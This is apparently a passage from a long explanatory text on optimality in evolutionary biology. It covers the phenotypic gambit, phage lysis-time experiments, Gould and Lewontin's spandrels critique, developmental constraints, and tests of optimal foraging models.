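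Hammerstein (1996) compared an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several stops before the end of the line. The temporary stops depend heavily on genetics. At the final stop, no mutation that could be expected in the long run would dislodge the population. Hammerstein showed that this stop has to be a Nash equilibrium, where each animal's strategy is the best it can use given what the others do. Biologists could then predict the final stop from the strategies' effects on fitness alone, as the phenotypic gambit requires.

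The sickle-cell population is at a temporary stop. A mutation that protected people from malaria without causing anemia, whether they carried one copy or two, would give its carriers a fitness of 1 in a population that averages 0.911. With an advantage of nearly 10 percent, the mutation would spread quickly once established. But someone has to be born with it, and malaria has to remain common in the meantime. Eshel and Feldman accept this limitation and expect long-term predictions to hold only if selection on the trait stays the same while the population moves slowly from stop to stop. A population that has recently colonized a new habitat is more likely to be at a temporary stop.

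How much the defense achieves depends on what people mean when they say that selection maximizes fitness. Birch separates four claims:

| | Where evolution stops | Where evolution is heading |
|---|---|---|
| Average fitness | A population is stable only when its average fitness is at a peak | Selection reliably increases average fitness |
| Individual fitness | A population is stable only when every individual has the best phenotype available to it | Selection reliably moves the population toward that state |

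He argues that none of these claims implies any of the others. In the sickle-cell example, selection brings average fitness to its peak of 0.911, where the sickle gene makes up 11 percent of the total. Average fitness is 0.900 without the gene and 0.904 when it makes up 20 percent. Yet most individuals at the peak don't have the best phenotype. If the gene starts at 50 percent, selection raises average fitness from 0.775 to 0.911 but reduces the share of people with the best phenotype from 50 percent to 20. In the hawk-dove example, by contrast, no individual at the stable mixture could do better by switching, but the average payoff is lower than it would be in a population of doves.

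Neither claim about average fitness holds in general. Moran's model contradicts both, even when each type's fitness is fixed. When fitness depends on what others do, a population can settle at an equilibrium where average fitness is at its lowest, as Sacks found in a 1967 model.

Fisher's *fundamental theorem of natural selection* is correct, but it doesn't show that average fitness always rises, although biologists have often cited it to defend that idea. In this theorem, the rate of increase in average fitness due to changes in gene frequencies equals the additive genetic variance in fitness, roughly the variation that comes from genes' separate effects added together. A variance can't be negative, so this increase can't be either. But Fisher was calculating the change that would occur if each gene's average effect stayed constant. A gene's effect often depends on which other genes are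 common, and selection changes that. The sickle gene, for example, is helpful on average when it is rare and harmful when it is common. The total change in average fitness can therefore be negative.

Hammerstein's argument supports the claim that individuals do their best where evolution finally stops, but it doesn't establish that populations reliably get there. Whether they do depends on how quickly useful mutations arise and how quickly the environment changes. Grafen has tried to connect selection with individual fitness without relying on mutation. He proved that, in a wide range of models, every individual has the best available phenotype exactly when selection has nothing left to act on. But his definition of this state oddly covers a population in which everyone has one sickle gene, even though the next generation will include people with none and people with two, and selection will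 start at once. Grafen acknowledged that this looks somewhat evasive.

Birch concludes that the phenotypic gambit is a bet, with no general proof behind it. He thinks biologists can reasonably use it to generate hypotheses, because it has repeatedly led to credible ones. But if a model's prediction is correct only because the genetics happened not to stop selection from reaching the optimum, biologists can't know from the model alone how the trait evolved.

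### Evolving viruses toward a calculated optimum

Biologists can directly test whether selection reaches the optimum in organisms that evolve fast enough to watch, such as bacteriophages (phages), which are viruses that infect bacteria. Many phages multiply inside a bacterium and then burst it open, a process called *lysis*. A phage that waits longer before lysis releases more offspring, but releases them later.

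Suppose the first new viruses are complete *E* minutes after infection, more accumulate at a constant rate, and the cell bursts after *L* minutes. The number released is then proportional to *L* − *E*, called the *lysis interval*. Waiting one more minute increases that number by a fraction 1/(*L* − *E*). But if the phage population is growing at a rate *r* per minute, viruses released a minute later contribute less to future generations by a fraction *r*. The best time to burst the cell is when the two are equal:

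*L* − *E* = 1/*r*.

The reasoning is much the same as in the marginal value theorem, with the bacterium as the patch.

Chantranupong and Heineman (2012), in *A common, non-optimal phenotypic endpoint in experimental adaptations of bacteriophage lysis time*, let two related phages, ΦX174 and ST-1, evolve in flasks of bacteria. They used a fuller version of the formula, which allows for cells bursting at different times. To give ΦX174 more genetic variation, they mixed in two strains that had already adapted to similar conditions. They also grew it on bacteria that lack the protein slyD, which the original virus needs to burst the cell. Mutants that could burst these cells appeared easily, and the researchers let them evolve further with either plenty of bacteria or far fewer. Scarce bacteria slow the phage population's growth, so the best lysis interval is longer.

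| Phage and conditions | Best lysis interval (minutes) | Lysis interval after evolving (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| ΦX174 on normal bacteria | 5.5 | 11.4 |
| ΦX174 on bacteria without slyD | 5.5 | 11.2 |
| ΦX174 on scarce bacteria without slyD | 8.7 | 10.0 |
| ST-1 | 4.7 | 8.0 |

On normal bacteria, ΦX174 evolved for about 120 generations with no detectable move toward the optimum. Another line under similar conditions ended with a broadly similar total lysis time. ST-1 did move toward the optimum, from 10.4 minutes to 8.0. It also began producing new viruses about two minutes earlier, although the model treats the start of production as fixed.

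A mistake in the calculated optimum could explain the gap in any one row, but it doesn't easily explain why ΦX174 ended up at about the same interval when the researchers made a longer one better. Weak selection isn't a convincing explanation either. ΦX174's growth rate rose by 2.6 doublings per hour on normal bacteria, and by the model's estimate, reaching the best interval would have added another 4.3. At least 10,000 viruses went into each new flask, so drift is unlikely to have blocked an advantage that large.

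Chantranupong and Heineman think the most likely explanation is a genetic constraint. The only gene known to cause lysis in ΦX174 overlaps another gene, which the virus needs to assemble its shell. A mutation where they overlap can alter both proteins, so one that improves the timing of lysis may disrupt shell assembly. They think a lack of time to evolve is a less likely explanation, because the virus had quickly regained the ability to burst bacteria without slyD. That comparison isn't decisive, since a virus that can't burst its host gains far more from a single mutation than one that bursts it a few minutes late.

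In *An Optimal Lysis Time Maximizes Bacteriophage Fitness in Quasi-Continuous Culture*, Kannoly, Singh and Dennehy (2022) reached a more favorable conclusion with another phage, λ. They compared the normal virus, which bursts its host after about 63 minutes, with mutants whose lysis times ranged from 30 to 140 minutes. They let each strain grow for three hours, then moved a thousandth of the viruses to fresh bacteria. After five rounds, strains with lysis times between 60 and 100 minutes had produced the most viruses. Outside that range, output was up to a million times lower.

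They took this as support for the idea that such traits evolve to optimal values. But they did not let the viruses evolve toward an optimum or calculate one in advance. A range from 60 to 100 minutes is also easier to match than a single number. They had chosen the conditions partly through pilot experiments with the normal virus, and this choice might have favored lysis times like its own.

The results are compatible, since one virus can be near its optimum after a long history of selection even if others fail to reach theirs in a short experiment. Only an experiment like Chantranupong and Heineman's tests whether someone could have predicted what would evolve. Earlier experiments of that kind with the phage T7 also had mixed results.

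### Using visible traits to infer genetic ones

Biologists also use the term "phenotypic gambit" for the narrower assumption that correlations between animals' visible traits are a good guide to the genetic correlations between those traits. A genetic correlation measures how far the genes that increase one trait also increase or decrease another. It affects how selection on one trait changes the other, but it is much harder to estimate than a correlation between visible traits.

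The visible correlation between traits can mislead because good conditions can hide a trade-off, as with the birds that naturally laid large clutches. In *Testing the phenotypic gambit*, Hadfield, Nutall and colleagues (2007) moved blue tit chicks between nests to separate the effects of genes from those of the nest on four color traits and two skeletal ones. Sharing a nest produced positive correlations between all the traits, which obscured negative genetic correlations between some of the color and skeletal traits. They concluded that the gambit fails for these traits and urged caution in applying it to behavior and to life-history traits such as clutch size and lifespan.

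Later results have been less discouraging for behavior. *Exploring the genetics of nestling personality traits in a wild passerine bird*, also on blue tits, found that visible correlations between behaviors were an adequate guide to the genetic ones overall. But for aggression and docility during handling, the visible correlation was −0.46 and the genetic one −0.75. *Age-related changes and selective disappearance shape variation in bold-shy continuum in guppies* found that boldness and survival were correlated both visibly and genetically in captive guppies. Such agreement may be easier to find in a laboratory, where conditions vary less.

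*Evolutionary relationships between metabolism and behaviour require genetic correlations* summarizes wider evidence that visible correlations have often been good substitutes for genetic ones between body measurements and between behaviors, but rarely between life-history traits. Even where the two generally agree, they can differ considerably in size. The poor match for life-history traits is awkward for models like Lack's, because the harm that a large brood does to its parents' later reproduction is a relationship between such traits.

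The broader bet can hold even if this narrower assumption fails. Two traits with a genetic correlation of −0.75 will interfere with each other as they evolve, so a prediction for the next ten generations could be badly wrong. But because the correlation is imperfect, some genetic variation changes one trait without the other. If that variation persists and selection stays the same for long enough, both traits can still reach the values that selection favors.

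## The spandrels critique and the replies to it

When an animal falls short of a calculated optimum, the calculation may have left out a benefit, or selection may never have favored the trait at all. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), the paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin accused their colleagues of neglecting the second possibility.

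In "The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm", Gould and Lewontin criticized *adaptationism*, a family of views that give natural selection the main role in explaining organisms. They defended *pluralism*, the view that chance, constraint and history are also major causes of traits, though they still considered selection the most important mechanism of evolution. Gould later said in *The Pattern of Life's History* that he had written nearly all of the paper and meant it as an attack on the idea that selection is responsible for everything about the form of organisms.

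### The dome of St. Mark's

In St. Mark's Basilica in Venice, a dome rests on round arches that meet at right angles. This leaves four tapering triangular spaces, which Gould and Lewontin called spandrels. Each contains a mosaic of an evangelist, and below him a man pours water from a pitcher into the narrow corner. The arches are there to support the dome, and the artists made use of the spaces left between them. The mosaics fit so well, though, that a visitor might think the architect designed the arches to make room for them.

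In biology, a *spandrel* is a feature that exists as a by-product of how the organism is built, whatever use it serves now. Blood is red because of the chemistry of the protein that carries oxygen. Even if blushing helped people attract mates, that would not explain the color. *More Thumbs Than Rules* (Mastrogiorgio, Felin and colleagues, 2022) mentions the gaps between the skull bones of young mammals, which let the head squeeze through the birth canal. Darwin pointed out that young birds and reptiles have such gaps too, although they only have to break out of an egg. The gaps therefore probably didn't evolve to make birth easier.

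Critics later disputed the paper's architectural example. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in 1995 that the builders could have filled the corners under a dome in other ways, such as by putting a small arch across each one. The curved triangles in St. Mark's, called pendentives, were therefore a design choice, and Dennett suggested that the builders chose them because they make good surfaces for mosaics. Robert Mark, a historian of architecture and engineering, added in 1996 that pendentives help to stabilize the dome.

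Gould answered that a dome on four arches must leave some kind of space, whatever the builders put there. This shows that the space is a by-product, but its shape isn't one if the builders had several to choose from. An animal's trait can also be only partly a by-product, so a biologist who calls it a spandrel has to specify which feature of it was unavoidable.

### Replacing one adaptive story with another

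According to Gould and Lewontin, adaptationists begin by dividing an organism into traits and explaining each one as the best design for some purpose. But it isn't always clear what counts as a trait. The human chin, for example, results from the way two regions of the jaw grow, so it may be a side effect even though it looks like a part with its own purpose.

If a part looks badly designed, adaptationists explain the flaw as a trade-off for a benefit elsewhere. Such trade-offs exist, as the kestrels with enlarged broods showed, but a biologist who can always propose another never has to conclude that selection fell short. Gould and Lewontin compared this attitude to that of Dr. Pangloss, the philosopher in Voltaire's *Candide* who believes that everything is for the best.

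Gould and Lewontin also complained that biologists who reject one adaptive explanation usually just look for another. Biologists once thought the zigzag edges of some shells made them stronger, and later that the edges kept out large particles. They first thought horns and antlers were weapons against predators, and later that males used them to compete with each other. Gould and Lewontin accepted that the newer explanations might be right, and the one about antlers has held up well. But they argued that a failed explanation should also make biologists wonder whether the feature is for anything.

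Their most detailed example is a 1976 study of mountain bluebirds by David Barash. While the males of two pairs were away feeding, he placed a stuffed male near each nest, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterward, at ten-day intervals. The first time, the returning males attacked the stuffed bird and were aggressive toward their mates, but they were much less aggressive later. Barash reasoned that a male has more to lose from a rival before the eggs are laid, because the rival might father the chicks.

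But the males might have learned that the model was harmless. Barash could have checked by showing it to some males for the first time after the eggs were laid. When Morton and colleagues repeated the study with eastern bluebirds in 1978, the males never attacked their mates after inspecting the model. Morton's team suggested that replacement females might be scarce in their species and common in Barash's, so that only Barash's males could easily replace a mate they drove away. The team added that any careful study would presumably agree with evolutionary theory, and Gould and Lewontin asked in response what good a theory is if it cannot fail in a careful study.

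The evolutionary biologist David Queller parodied Gould and Lewontin's paper in *The Spaniels of St. Marx and the Panglossian Paradox* (1995). He imitated their literary style and portrayed their paper as part of a political attack on sociobiology, the study of the evolution of social behavior. He also argued that an adaptive story is a hypothesis biologists can test. He conceded that in the 1970s they had sometimes produced such hypotheses with little regard for the evidence, but he argued that testing takes time and that many of the ideas had since turned out well.

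The bluebird case partly supports him. Barash's explanation led to a prediction about a related species, and the prediction failed. Morton and colleagues could have tested their own explanation too, for example by removing females and timing how long the males took to find new mates. Proposing a new adaptive explanation is reasonable if someone then tests it on new evidence, but often nobody does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism*, three decades after the critique biologists were still claiming that traits were optimal without considering even one alternative.

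John Maynard Smith had answered an earlier form of the complaint in 1978. He argued that testing an optimality model tests its particular assumptions about the strategy set, the currency and the constraints, while the modeler takes for granted that selection has optimized something. When redshank choose food that gives them energy more slowly, for example, this is evidence that energy per second is the wrong currency, not evidence against the theory of natural selection. Geoffrey Parker and Maynard Smith repeated the point in 1990, writing that biologists use such models to understand particular adaptations, not to demonstrate that selection produces optimal solutions.

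This defends the models well, because the prey-choice model made a surprising prediction about the abundance of poorer prey that an experiment could have refuted. But the defense also implies that if biologists respond to every failure by changing the model, they can't count the successes as strong evidence that animals are generally optimal. Gould and Lewontin's charge still applies to anyone who uses the models that way.

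### Which explanation to try first

Gould and Lewontin listed five alternatives to the usual explanation, in which selection favored a trait for what it does now:

- A trait may spread by genetic drift, without any help from selection.
- Selection may have acted on something else. Some mites, flies and beetles that live on short-lived supplies of fungus reproduce while they are still larvae. Selection favored breeding quickly, and their juvenile bodies are a by-product.
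- Selection and good design can come apart. Corals and sponges often suit the currents they live in because the water shapes them as they grow. Genetically identical parts of one colony can take different shapes in different places.
- There may be several good solutions to one problem. *Cerion* land snails on windy, rocky coasts nearly always have white, thick, squat shells. They have at least two ways of becoming white, two of becoming thick and three of becoming squat, and all 12 combinations exist in the Bahamas. Which one a population has may be an accident of history.
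- An organism may have found a use for a part that already existed for other reasons, as with the spandrels.

Selection can also spread a trait that leaves no one better off, as in the hawk-dove game. Lewontin imagined a mutation that doubles the number of eggs a female lays. Suppose each female lays 100 eggs, and there is enough food for two of her young to survive. While the mutation is rare, a female who lays 200 eggs will have about four surviving young. Once every female lays 200, each will again have two.

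Most biologists already accepted that natural selection doesn't explain every trait. Gould and Lewontin expected this objection, and replied that their colleagues admitted the alternatives to adaptation in principle but ignored them when they studied a particular organism.

The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr defended part of this practice in 1983, though he did not believe that every trait was optimal. He argued that biologists should look for an adaptive explanation first and attribute a trait to chance only after adaptive explanations had failed, because nobody can prove that chance produced it. Dennett made a related argument, comparing biologists to engineers who take apart an unfamiliar machine and must assume that its parts have a purpose to find out how it works.

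An anecdote that Gould and Lewontin borrowed from the Victorian scientist Francis Galton shows both the strength and the weakness of this approach. When the philosopher Herbert Spencer visited Galton's laboratory, Galton told him that researchers were studying fingerprint ridges in unborn children to find out how the ridges formed. Spencer said they should start with the purpose of the ridges, which he thought was obviously to protect the openings of the sweat glands between them. Galton replied that the glands open along the tops of the ridges. Spencer's guess was wrong, but it was specific enough for one observation to refute it.

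Mayr's rule works best when the only alternative is chance. Even then, the size of the trait's effect matters. Biochemists have long argued about whether many genetic changes have any effect on the organism. Dawkins pointed out in *Constraints on Perfection* that the dispute over adaptationism is about traits large enough to see, so evidence of drift in DNA doesn't settle it.

The rule is less convincing when the alternative explanation is that a trait is a by-product, because by-product hypotheses make their own predictions. Gould and Lewontin suggested that *Tyrannosaurus* had tiny arms because of how its body proportions changed as its head and hind legs became larger. Biologists can test this by comparing the proportions of related dinosaurs, but they may never do so if they have to exhaust the adaptive explanations first.

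Biologists did start to mention the alternatives more often. Queller, drawing on a study of how scientists cited the paper, reported that many of them listed Gould and Lewontin's alternatives, explained why these did not fit their case and settled on an adaptive explanation. He took this as a sign that the alternatives had not been very productive. But if those scientists really tested the alternatives, they were doing what Gould and Lewontin had asked.

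### Clams, centipedes and a long nerve

The example in Gould and Lewontin closest to a spandrel comes from the German paleontologist Adolf Seilacher. Many clams and other shelled animals have V-shaped lines in their ribs, colors or minerals. In most of them, the pattern can't do much. Some clams with colored lines live buried in mud, and others have an outer layer thick enough to hide the colors. But one species uses the lines as camouflage, and another has transparent triangles in its shell that let light through to the algae living underneath.

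Seilacher thought the pattern comes from the way shells grow and that a few species later found uses for it. He noticed that it varies a lot between individuals where it has no apparent function, and much less where it seems useful. We would expect this if selection keeps the pattern accurate only in species that use it.

A *developmental constraint* is a limit or bias in the variants that an organism's development can produce. Adult centipedes, for example, have between 15 and 191 pairs of legs, and the number of pairs is odd in all but rare abnormal individuals. In some species, one animal may have 47 pairs and another 49, but none normally has 48. It is hard to think of a reason why 48 pairs would be worse than both 47 and 49 everywhere centipedes live.

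The way embryos grow offers a better explanation. In 2004, Ariel Chipman, Wallace Arthur and Michael Akam found that embryos of a coastal centipede mark out trunk segments two at a time. The first pair of trunk limbs becomes venomous claws, which leaves an odd number of pairs for walking. This can't be the full explanation, because the embryos add their last segments one at a time. But selection seems able to change the number of legs only in steps of two pairs. If a biologist calculated that 48 pairs were best, the right prediction would be 47 or 49.

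The recurrent laryngeal nerve illustrates the influence of evolutionary history. It connects the brain to the voice box, but on the left side of the body it runs down into the chest, loops around the main artery from the heart and runs back up the neck. In a giraffe, the detour is several meters long. In fish, the corresponding nerve takes a fairly direct path past the blood vessels of the gills. As the ancestors of mammals evolved necks, their hearts came to lie farther from their heads, and the artery pulled the nerve down with it.

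Each small increase in neck length made the nerve only slightly longer. To take a direct route, the nerve would have to pass on the other side of the artery in the embryo, and it can't move there gradually because the artery is in the way. So the looped nerve is probably a local optimum. A direct nerve is possible, but the known way of producing one comes with a defect. The nerve on the right side normally loops around a different artery. In fewer than one person in a hundred, that artery develops in the wrong place and the nerve runs straight to the voice box, but the misplaced artery can make it hard to swallow.

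Hardly anyone disputes this account of the nerve, but biologists differ in how they describe it. Maynard Smith and other modelers treat constraints as background, so they would say that selection produced the best route available in an embryo of that kind. Gould and Lewontin would say that the embryo's layout explains the route. Their description is more informative here, because the layout accounts for almost everything surprising about the route.

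### The dispute over the female orgasm

It is much harder to tell whether a trait is a by-product when it might also be useful. In 1979, the anthropologist Donald Symons proposed that female orgasm is a by-product, much like male nipples. Selection strongly favors orgasm in men, because they normally ejaculate when they have one. The tissue involved forms in the embryo before the sexes differ, so women have it too.

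In a 2005 book, the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd examined about twenty adaptive explanations of the female orgasm and found that none had good support. One is that orgasms reward women for having intercourse. But in the surveys Lloyd collected, only about a quarter of women nearly always had an orgasm during intercourse, so the reward would be unreliable. Another is that orgasms help a woman retain sperm. Lloyd pointed out that most of the samples in the main study behind this claim came from a single couple.

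Later studies have not settled the question. Brendan Zietsch and Pekka Santtila reasoned in 2011 that if the female orgasm is a by-product of the male one, the same genes should affect both. In a large sample of Finnish twins and siblings, they found similarities between siblings of the same sex but not between brothers and sisters. Lloyd and two colleagues objected that the study had compared how quickly men had orgasms with how easily or often women did, which are different things. In 2013, Zietsch and Santtila found almost no relationship between how often women had orgasms and how many children they had. This is evidence against a large benefit today, although contraception makes present family size a poor guide to the past.

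In 2016, Mihaela Pavličev and Günter Wagner proposed that the female orgasm is left over from an older reflex. In rabbits and some other mammals, mating causes the female to release eggs. Human ancestors may have had a similar reflex that stopped triggering egg release when they began to release eggs on a regular cycle. Pavličev, Wagner and colleagues later gave rabbits fluoxetine, an antidepressant that makes it harder for many people to have orgasms. The treated rabbits released about 30 percent fewer eggs after mating. This suggests that human orgasm and the rabbit reflex may share some chemistry, but it doesn't establish that one evolved from the other.

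If Pavličev and Wagner are right, the female orgasm descends from a trait that selection once favored in females, and Symons's by-product explanation is at best incomplete. His proposal is still plausible because the sexes share the relevant tissue and the adaptive explanations are weak. But a lack of evidence for adaptive explanations is not direct evidence for a by-product, and a by-product explanation can also sound convincing before anyone has tested it.

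### Constraints on adaptation and on form

In their book on foraging, Stephens and Krebs argued in reply that biologists need optimality models to discover constraints, because they can't tell that something is limiting an animal until they have calculated what it would do without that limit. For example, if a bird keeps choosing the poorer of two foods, biologists might discover that it can't see the difference.

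Amundson (1994), in *Two Concepts of Constraint*, replied that this covers only one of two meanings of "constraint". A *constraint on adaptation* keeps an organism from being as well adapted as it could be. A *constraint on form* keeps development from producing certain shapes or patterns, whether or not those would be better. The odd number of leg pairs in centipedes is clearly a constraint on form, but it may not be a constraint on adaptation, since a centipede with 48 pairs might do no better than one with 47.

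His main example is the way leaves spiral around a stem. In one common pattern, the stem has five leaves for every three turns, and the sixth leaf sits directly above the first. Other plants have eight leaves in five turns, or thirteen in eight. The numbers come from the Fibonacci series, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. The turn from one leaf to the next is then

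- 3/5 of a circle, or 216°,
- 5/8 of a circle, or 225°,
- 8/13 of a circle, or about 221.5°.

The angles approach 222.5°, which is the same as turning 137.5° the other way. At exactly this angle, no leaf would sit directly above another. In the nineteenth century, the mathematician Chauncey Wright therefore suggested that the spirals keep leaves from shading each other. But the patterns with small numbers, in which leaves overlap often, are more common than those with large ones. Countless other angles would also prevent exact overlap, so shading can't explain why plants use this one.

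In 1977, Graeme Mitchison showed that leaves will form Fibonacci spirals if each growing leaf gives off a chemical that stops new leaves from forming too close to it. His explanation does not depend on whether the pattern helps the plant. In 1988, Karl Niklas simulated plants and found that some leaf patterns catch less light than others, but that a plant can make up for a poor pattern by spacing or tilting its leaves differently. He concluded that the spirals are not, strictly speaking, a developmental constraint.

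Amundson argued that the two results are compatible. Development restricts which spirals a plant can have, but this need not reduce how much light the plant catches. Niklas found no constraint because he was looking only for harm to the plant.

This answers Stephens and Krebs, since Mitchison could study a constraint on form without calculating an optimum. But it also makes the challenge to optimality models narrower. To show that a constraint on form reduces fitness, a biologist has to know how well the missing variants would have done. Amundson gives the example of the upper arm and thigh, which each have a single bone in all four-limbed animals. Development may rule out two bones, but nobody knows whether two would be better.

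### Evidence that development biases evolution

In 1982, the biologist Pere Alberch proposed a thought experiment to test whether selection or developmental constraints explain why only some of the body shapes we can imagine exist in nature. Suppose that researchers took a species, removed nearly all selection and caused as many mutations as possible. If the missing shapes appeared, selection must have been eliminating them. If most of them still didn't appear, development probably can't produce them.

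Breeding experiments can answer a similar question by selecting for unusual combinations of traits. The African butterfly *Bicyclus anynana* has eyespots on its wings, and if one is large, the others tend to be too. Patrícia Beldade and colleagues reported in 2002 that after 25 generations of selective breeding they could enlarge one eyespot while shrinking another. In 2008, Cerisse Allen and colleagues tried the same with color. They could change the colors of two eyespots together but not in opposite directions.

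In the original population, the eyespots had been correlated with one another about as strongly in size as in color, so the visible correlations were no guide to which trait would resist selection. The difference in response seems to come from development. Each eyespot's size depends on a local signal, while its color depends on how the tissue of the whole wing responds to the signal. Species related to *B. anynana* also show more varied combinations of eyespot size than of color.

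Bias in mutation can also affect evolution without ruling anything out. David Houle and colleagues measured more than 50,000 fly wings and reported in 2017 that the features mutation changes most have also evolved fastest over the last 40 million years. A shortage of variation, the simplest explanation, can't have been the main limit, because the wings changed far more slowly than the supply of mutations allowed.

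In 2025, Patrick Rohner and David Berger extended the comparison to more than 900 kinds of flies and 185 million years. They again found that how wings vary within a species predicts how they differ between species. They suggested that selection may have caused both patterns, by favoring certain combinations of wing shape and body size for so long that development came to produce those combinations more easily. An adaptationist and a pluralist could each cite this result as support. It supports the view that development is a useful guide to how a trait will evolve, but leaves open how much selection shaped development.

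Results like these are one reason many researchers now prefer to speak of *evolvability*, the capacity to evolve. In *From developmental constraint to evolvability*, Brigandt describes how that term displaced "constraint" in the 1990s. On one account, the idea of constraint had been useful for criticizing adaptationism but did little to explain what did evolve. Amundson makes a similar point in *Why are developmental constraints "constraints"?*, that development enables change as much as it restricts it.

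The clearest evidence that the supply of variation affects the outcome of selection comes from microbes. Alejandro Cano and colleagues reported in 2022 that in yeast and two species of bacteria, different kinds of mutation contribute to adaptation roughly in proportion to how often they occur.

Suppose one mutation gives a 1 percent advantage and another gives 2 percent, but the first occurs ten times as often. The second is about twice as likely to establish itself each time it appears. If both are so rare that one usually spreads before the other gets started, the first will win about five times for every win by the second. In a population large enough for both to be present at once, the second will usually win.

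## How a claim of optimality can be tested

An animal can fall short of a calculated optimum because of genetics, chance or development, or because the calculation is wrong. A biologist whose model fails therefore has many ways to repair it. Some critics have concluded that no observation could count against the claim that animals behave optimally.

### The charge that failed models are always rescued

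Pierce and Ollason (1987) argued in *Eight Reasons Why Optimal Foraging Theory Is a Complete Waste of Time* that if an animal doesn't maximize what a biologist expected, the biologist can always say that the behavior has some other function. They compared this to how astronomers once added small circles, called epicycles, to the orbits they thought the planets followed around the earth. The epicycles made the predictions very accurate, even though the planets don't orbit the earth.

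In Cowie's experiment, great tits stayed in patches longer than the marginal value theorem predicted. Cowie had assumed that traveling and searching used energy at about the same rate. When he allowed for a difference, the gap between the prediction and the data was no longer statistically significant. Pierce and Ollason objected that he should have measured both rates before concluding that the birds foraged optimally.

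They also noticed that poor data make a model look better when researchers hope to find no difference between its predictions and the data. Suppose the theorem predicts stays of 20 seconds, but a bird's true average is 24 seconds, with a standard deviation of 8. With 9 visits, the standard error of the average is 2.7 seconds, so a gap of 4 seconds could easily be chance. With 64 visits, the standard error is 1 second, and the same gap clearly contradicts the theorem.

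In the same issue of the journal, Stephen Stearns and Paul Schmid-Hempel replied that most of the critique misunderstood optimality models, although they agreed with some of its points about foraging studies. Pierce and Ollason had complained that if fitness just means reproductive output, saying that selection maximizes fitness explains nothing. Stearns and Schmid-Hempel answered that the deepest principles of every science are circular in this way, and that "fitness" has a definite meaning within each model.

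Like Maynard Smith, Nonacs and Dill (1993) argued in *Is Satisficing an Alternative to Optimal Foraging Theory?* that ecologists should test models of particular behaviors, not the general idea that a perfectly adapted animal leaves as many offspring as possible, which is true by definition.

This answers only part of the charge, because the general idea is still never at risk of being refuted. But rescuing a theory from a failed prediction can be good science. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory and proposed an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to its calculated position. They also proposed a planet to explain why Mercury strayed from its predicted orbit, but nobody found one, and Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained the orbit. Astronomers could check both proposals by looking for the planet, and Cowie's repair needed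 a similar check.

### Changing the currency for bees and ants

Honeybees often fly home with their crops only partly full of nectar. This is puzzling if a bee maximizes her net energy gain per second, because she has already spent time flying to the flowers. In 1985, Schmid-Hempel, Alejandro Kacelnik and Alasdair Houston proposed that bees maximize *efficiency* instead, the net energy they gain per unit of energy they spend. Nectar is heavy, so with each extra flower she visits, a bee spends more energy on the rest of the trip.

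These invented numbers show how the two currencies can disagree:

| | Return after 20 flowers | Return after 40 flowers |
|---|---|---|
| Joules collected | 100 | 200 |
| Joules spent | 5 | 12 |
| Length of trip in seconds | 400 | 700 |
| Net joules gained per second | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Net joules gained per joule spent | 19.0 | 15.7 |

The researchers trained bees to visit artificial flowers and varied the flight time between flowers. A bee that flies longer between flowers carries her load for longer, so she should go home with a smaller one. The bees did this, and their load sizes fit the efficiency model much better than the rate model, which predicted fuller crops.

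If this were the only evidence, Pierce and Ollason could reply that the researchers had picked the currency that fit. But earlier research had given a separate reason to expect efficiency to matter. It suggested that worker bees wear out and die after a roughly fixed amount of flying. If the bee in the table can spend 6,000 joules on foraging in her life, she will bring home a net 114,000 joules by taking small loads and only 94,000 by taking large ones. If predators killed most bees before they wore out, gaining energy quickly would matter more.

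Researchers can test the link between effort and death without looking at crop loads. In 1989, Schmid-Hempel and Thomas Wolf reported that bees carrying extra weights had shorter foraging lives. Efficiency still can't be the whole currency, because it ignores time. A bee that rested for an hour between trips and used almost no energy while resting would be nearly as efficient, but she would bring home much less nectar before winter.

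Nonacs and Dill described a change of currency and measured the new currency, growth, directly. They fed colonies of the ant *Lasius pallitarsis* one of five versions of a liquid diet, the weakest diluted to a sixteenth of full strength, and recorded how much the young in each colony grew. Growth did not increase in proportion to energy. Colonies on the full-strength diet did not grow significantly more than those on the half-strength diet.

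They then gave colonies a choice between two feeding places. When only the food differed, the ants preferred the richer food, and when only the danger differed, they preferred the safer place. When the richer food was in the more dangerous place, the difference in energy between the two foods did not significantly predict the ants' choices, but the difference in expected growth accounted for 82 percent of the variation in them.

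The experiment also tested how the ants traded off food against danger. Suppose each load from the dangerous place adds 20 micrograms more to the colony's young than a load from the safe place, but one ant dies for every 100 loads. If an ant weighs 2,000 micrograms, the gain equals the loss and the colony should have no preference. Nonacs and Dill found that colonies used the two places equally at about the point where the extra growth made up for the deaths.

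The researchers had measured growth on colonies that were not choosing between safe and dangerous food, so they could not adjust this currency to fit the choices they observed. Changing a currency or constraint is reasonable when researchers have this kind of separate evidence for it, or when it leads to a new prediction that could turn out to be false.

### Whether animals settle for good enough

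In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon proposed that people often choose an option that is good enough without looking for the best one. He called this *satisficing*. The ecologist David Ward argued in 1992 that animals might do the same. He cited a study of ground squirrels in which 63 percent ate the optimal diet and the rest reproduced less successfully. Ward reasoned that if selection produced optimal animals, genes for the better diet should have replaced the others.

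Nonacs and Dill replied that satisficing can't be tested unless someone specifies how much is enough. If enough means enough to survive and reproduce, every animal with offspring has satisficed. If satisficing means using a quick rule because time or information is short, the best quick rule is the optimum under that constraint. They also asked whether Ward would still see satisficing if 99 percent of the squirrels had the optimal diet. Ward had also cited Nonacs and Dill's ants, since a colony that only wanted enough food could be indifferent between the two most concentrated diets. But the colonies had consistently preferred the more concentrated one.

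Carmel and Ben-Haim (2005), in *Info-Gap Robust-Satisficing Model of Foraging Behavior*, tried to make the idea testable. In their model, an animal with *t* minutes left to feed can stay in its patch and expect to gain *g*₀ joules per minute, or use *c* joules to move and expect *g*₁ per minute elsewhere. In their version of the marginal value theorem, it should move when *g*₁*t* − *c* is greater than *g*₀*t*.

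But the animal's estimates could be wrong. Suppose it needs at least *G* joules. Carmel and Ben-Haim define the *robustness* of each option as the largest fraction by which the estimated rates could be wrong without leaving the animal short:

- for staying, 1 − *G*/(*g*₀*t*)
- for moving, 1 − (*G* + *c*)/(*g*₁*t*)

The animal chooses the more robust option. For example, an animal with 100 minutes left might expect to gain 4 joules per minute if it stays and 5 if it moves, with the move itself using 50 joules. Moving should yield 450 joules and staying 400, so by the theorem the animal should move.

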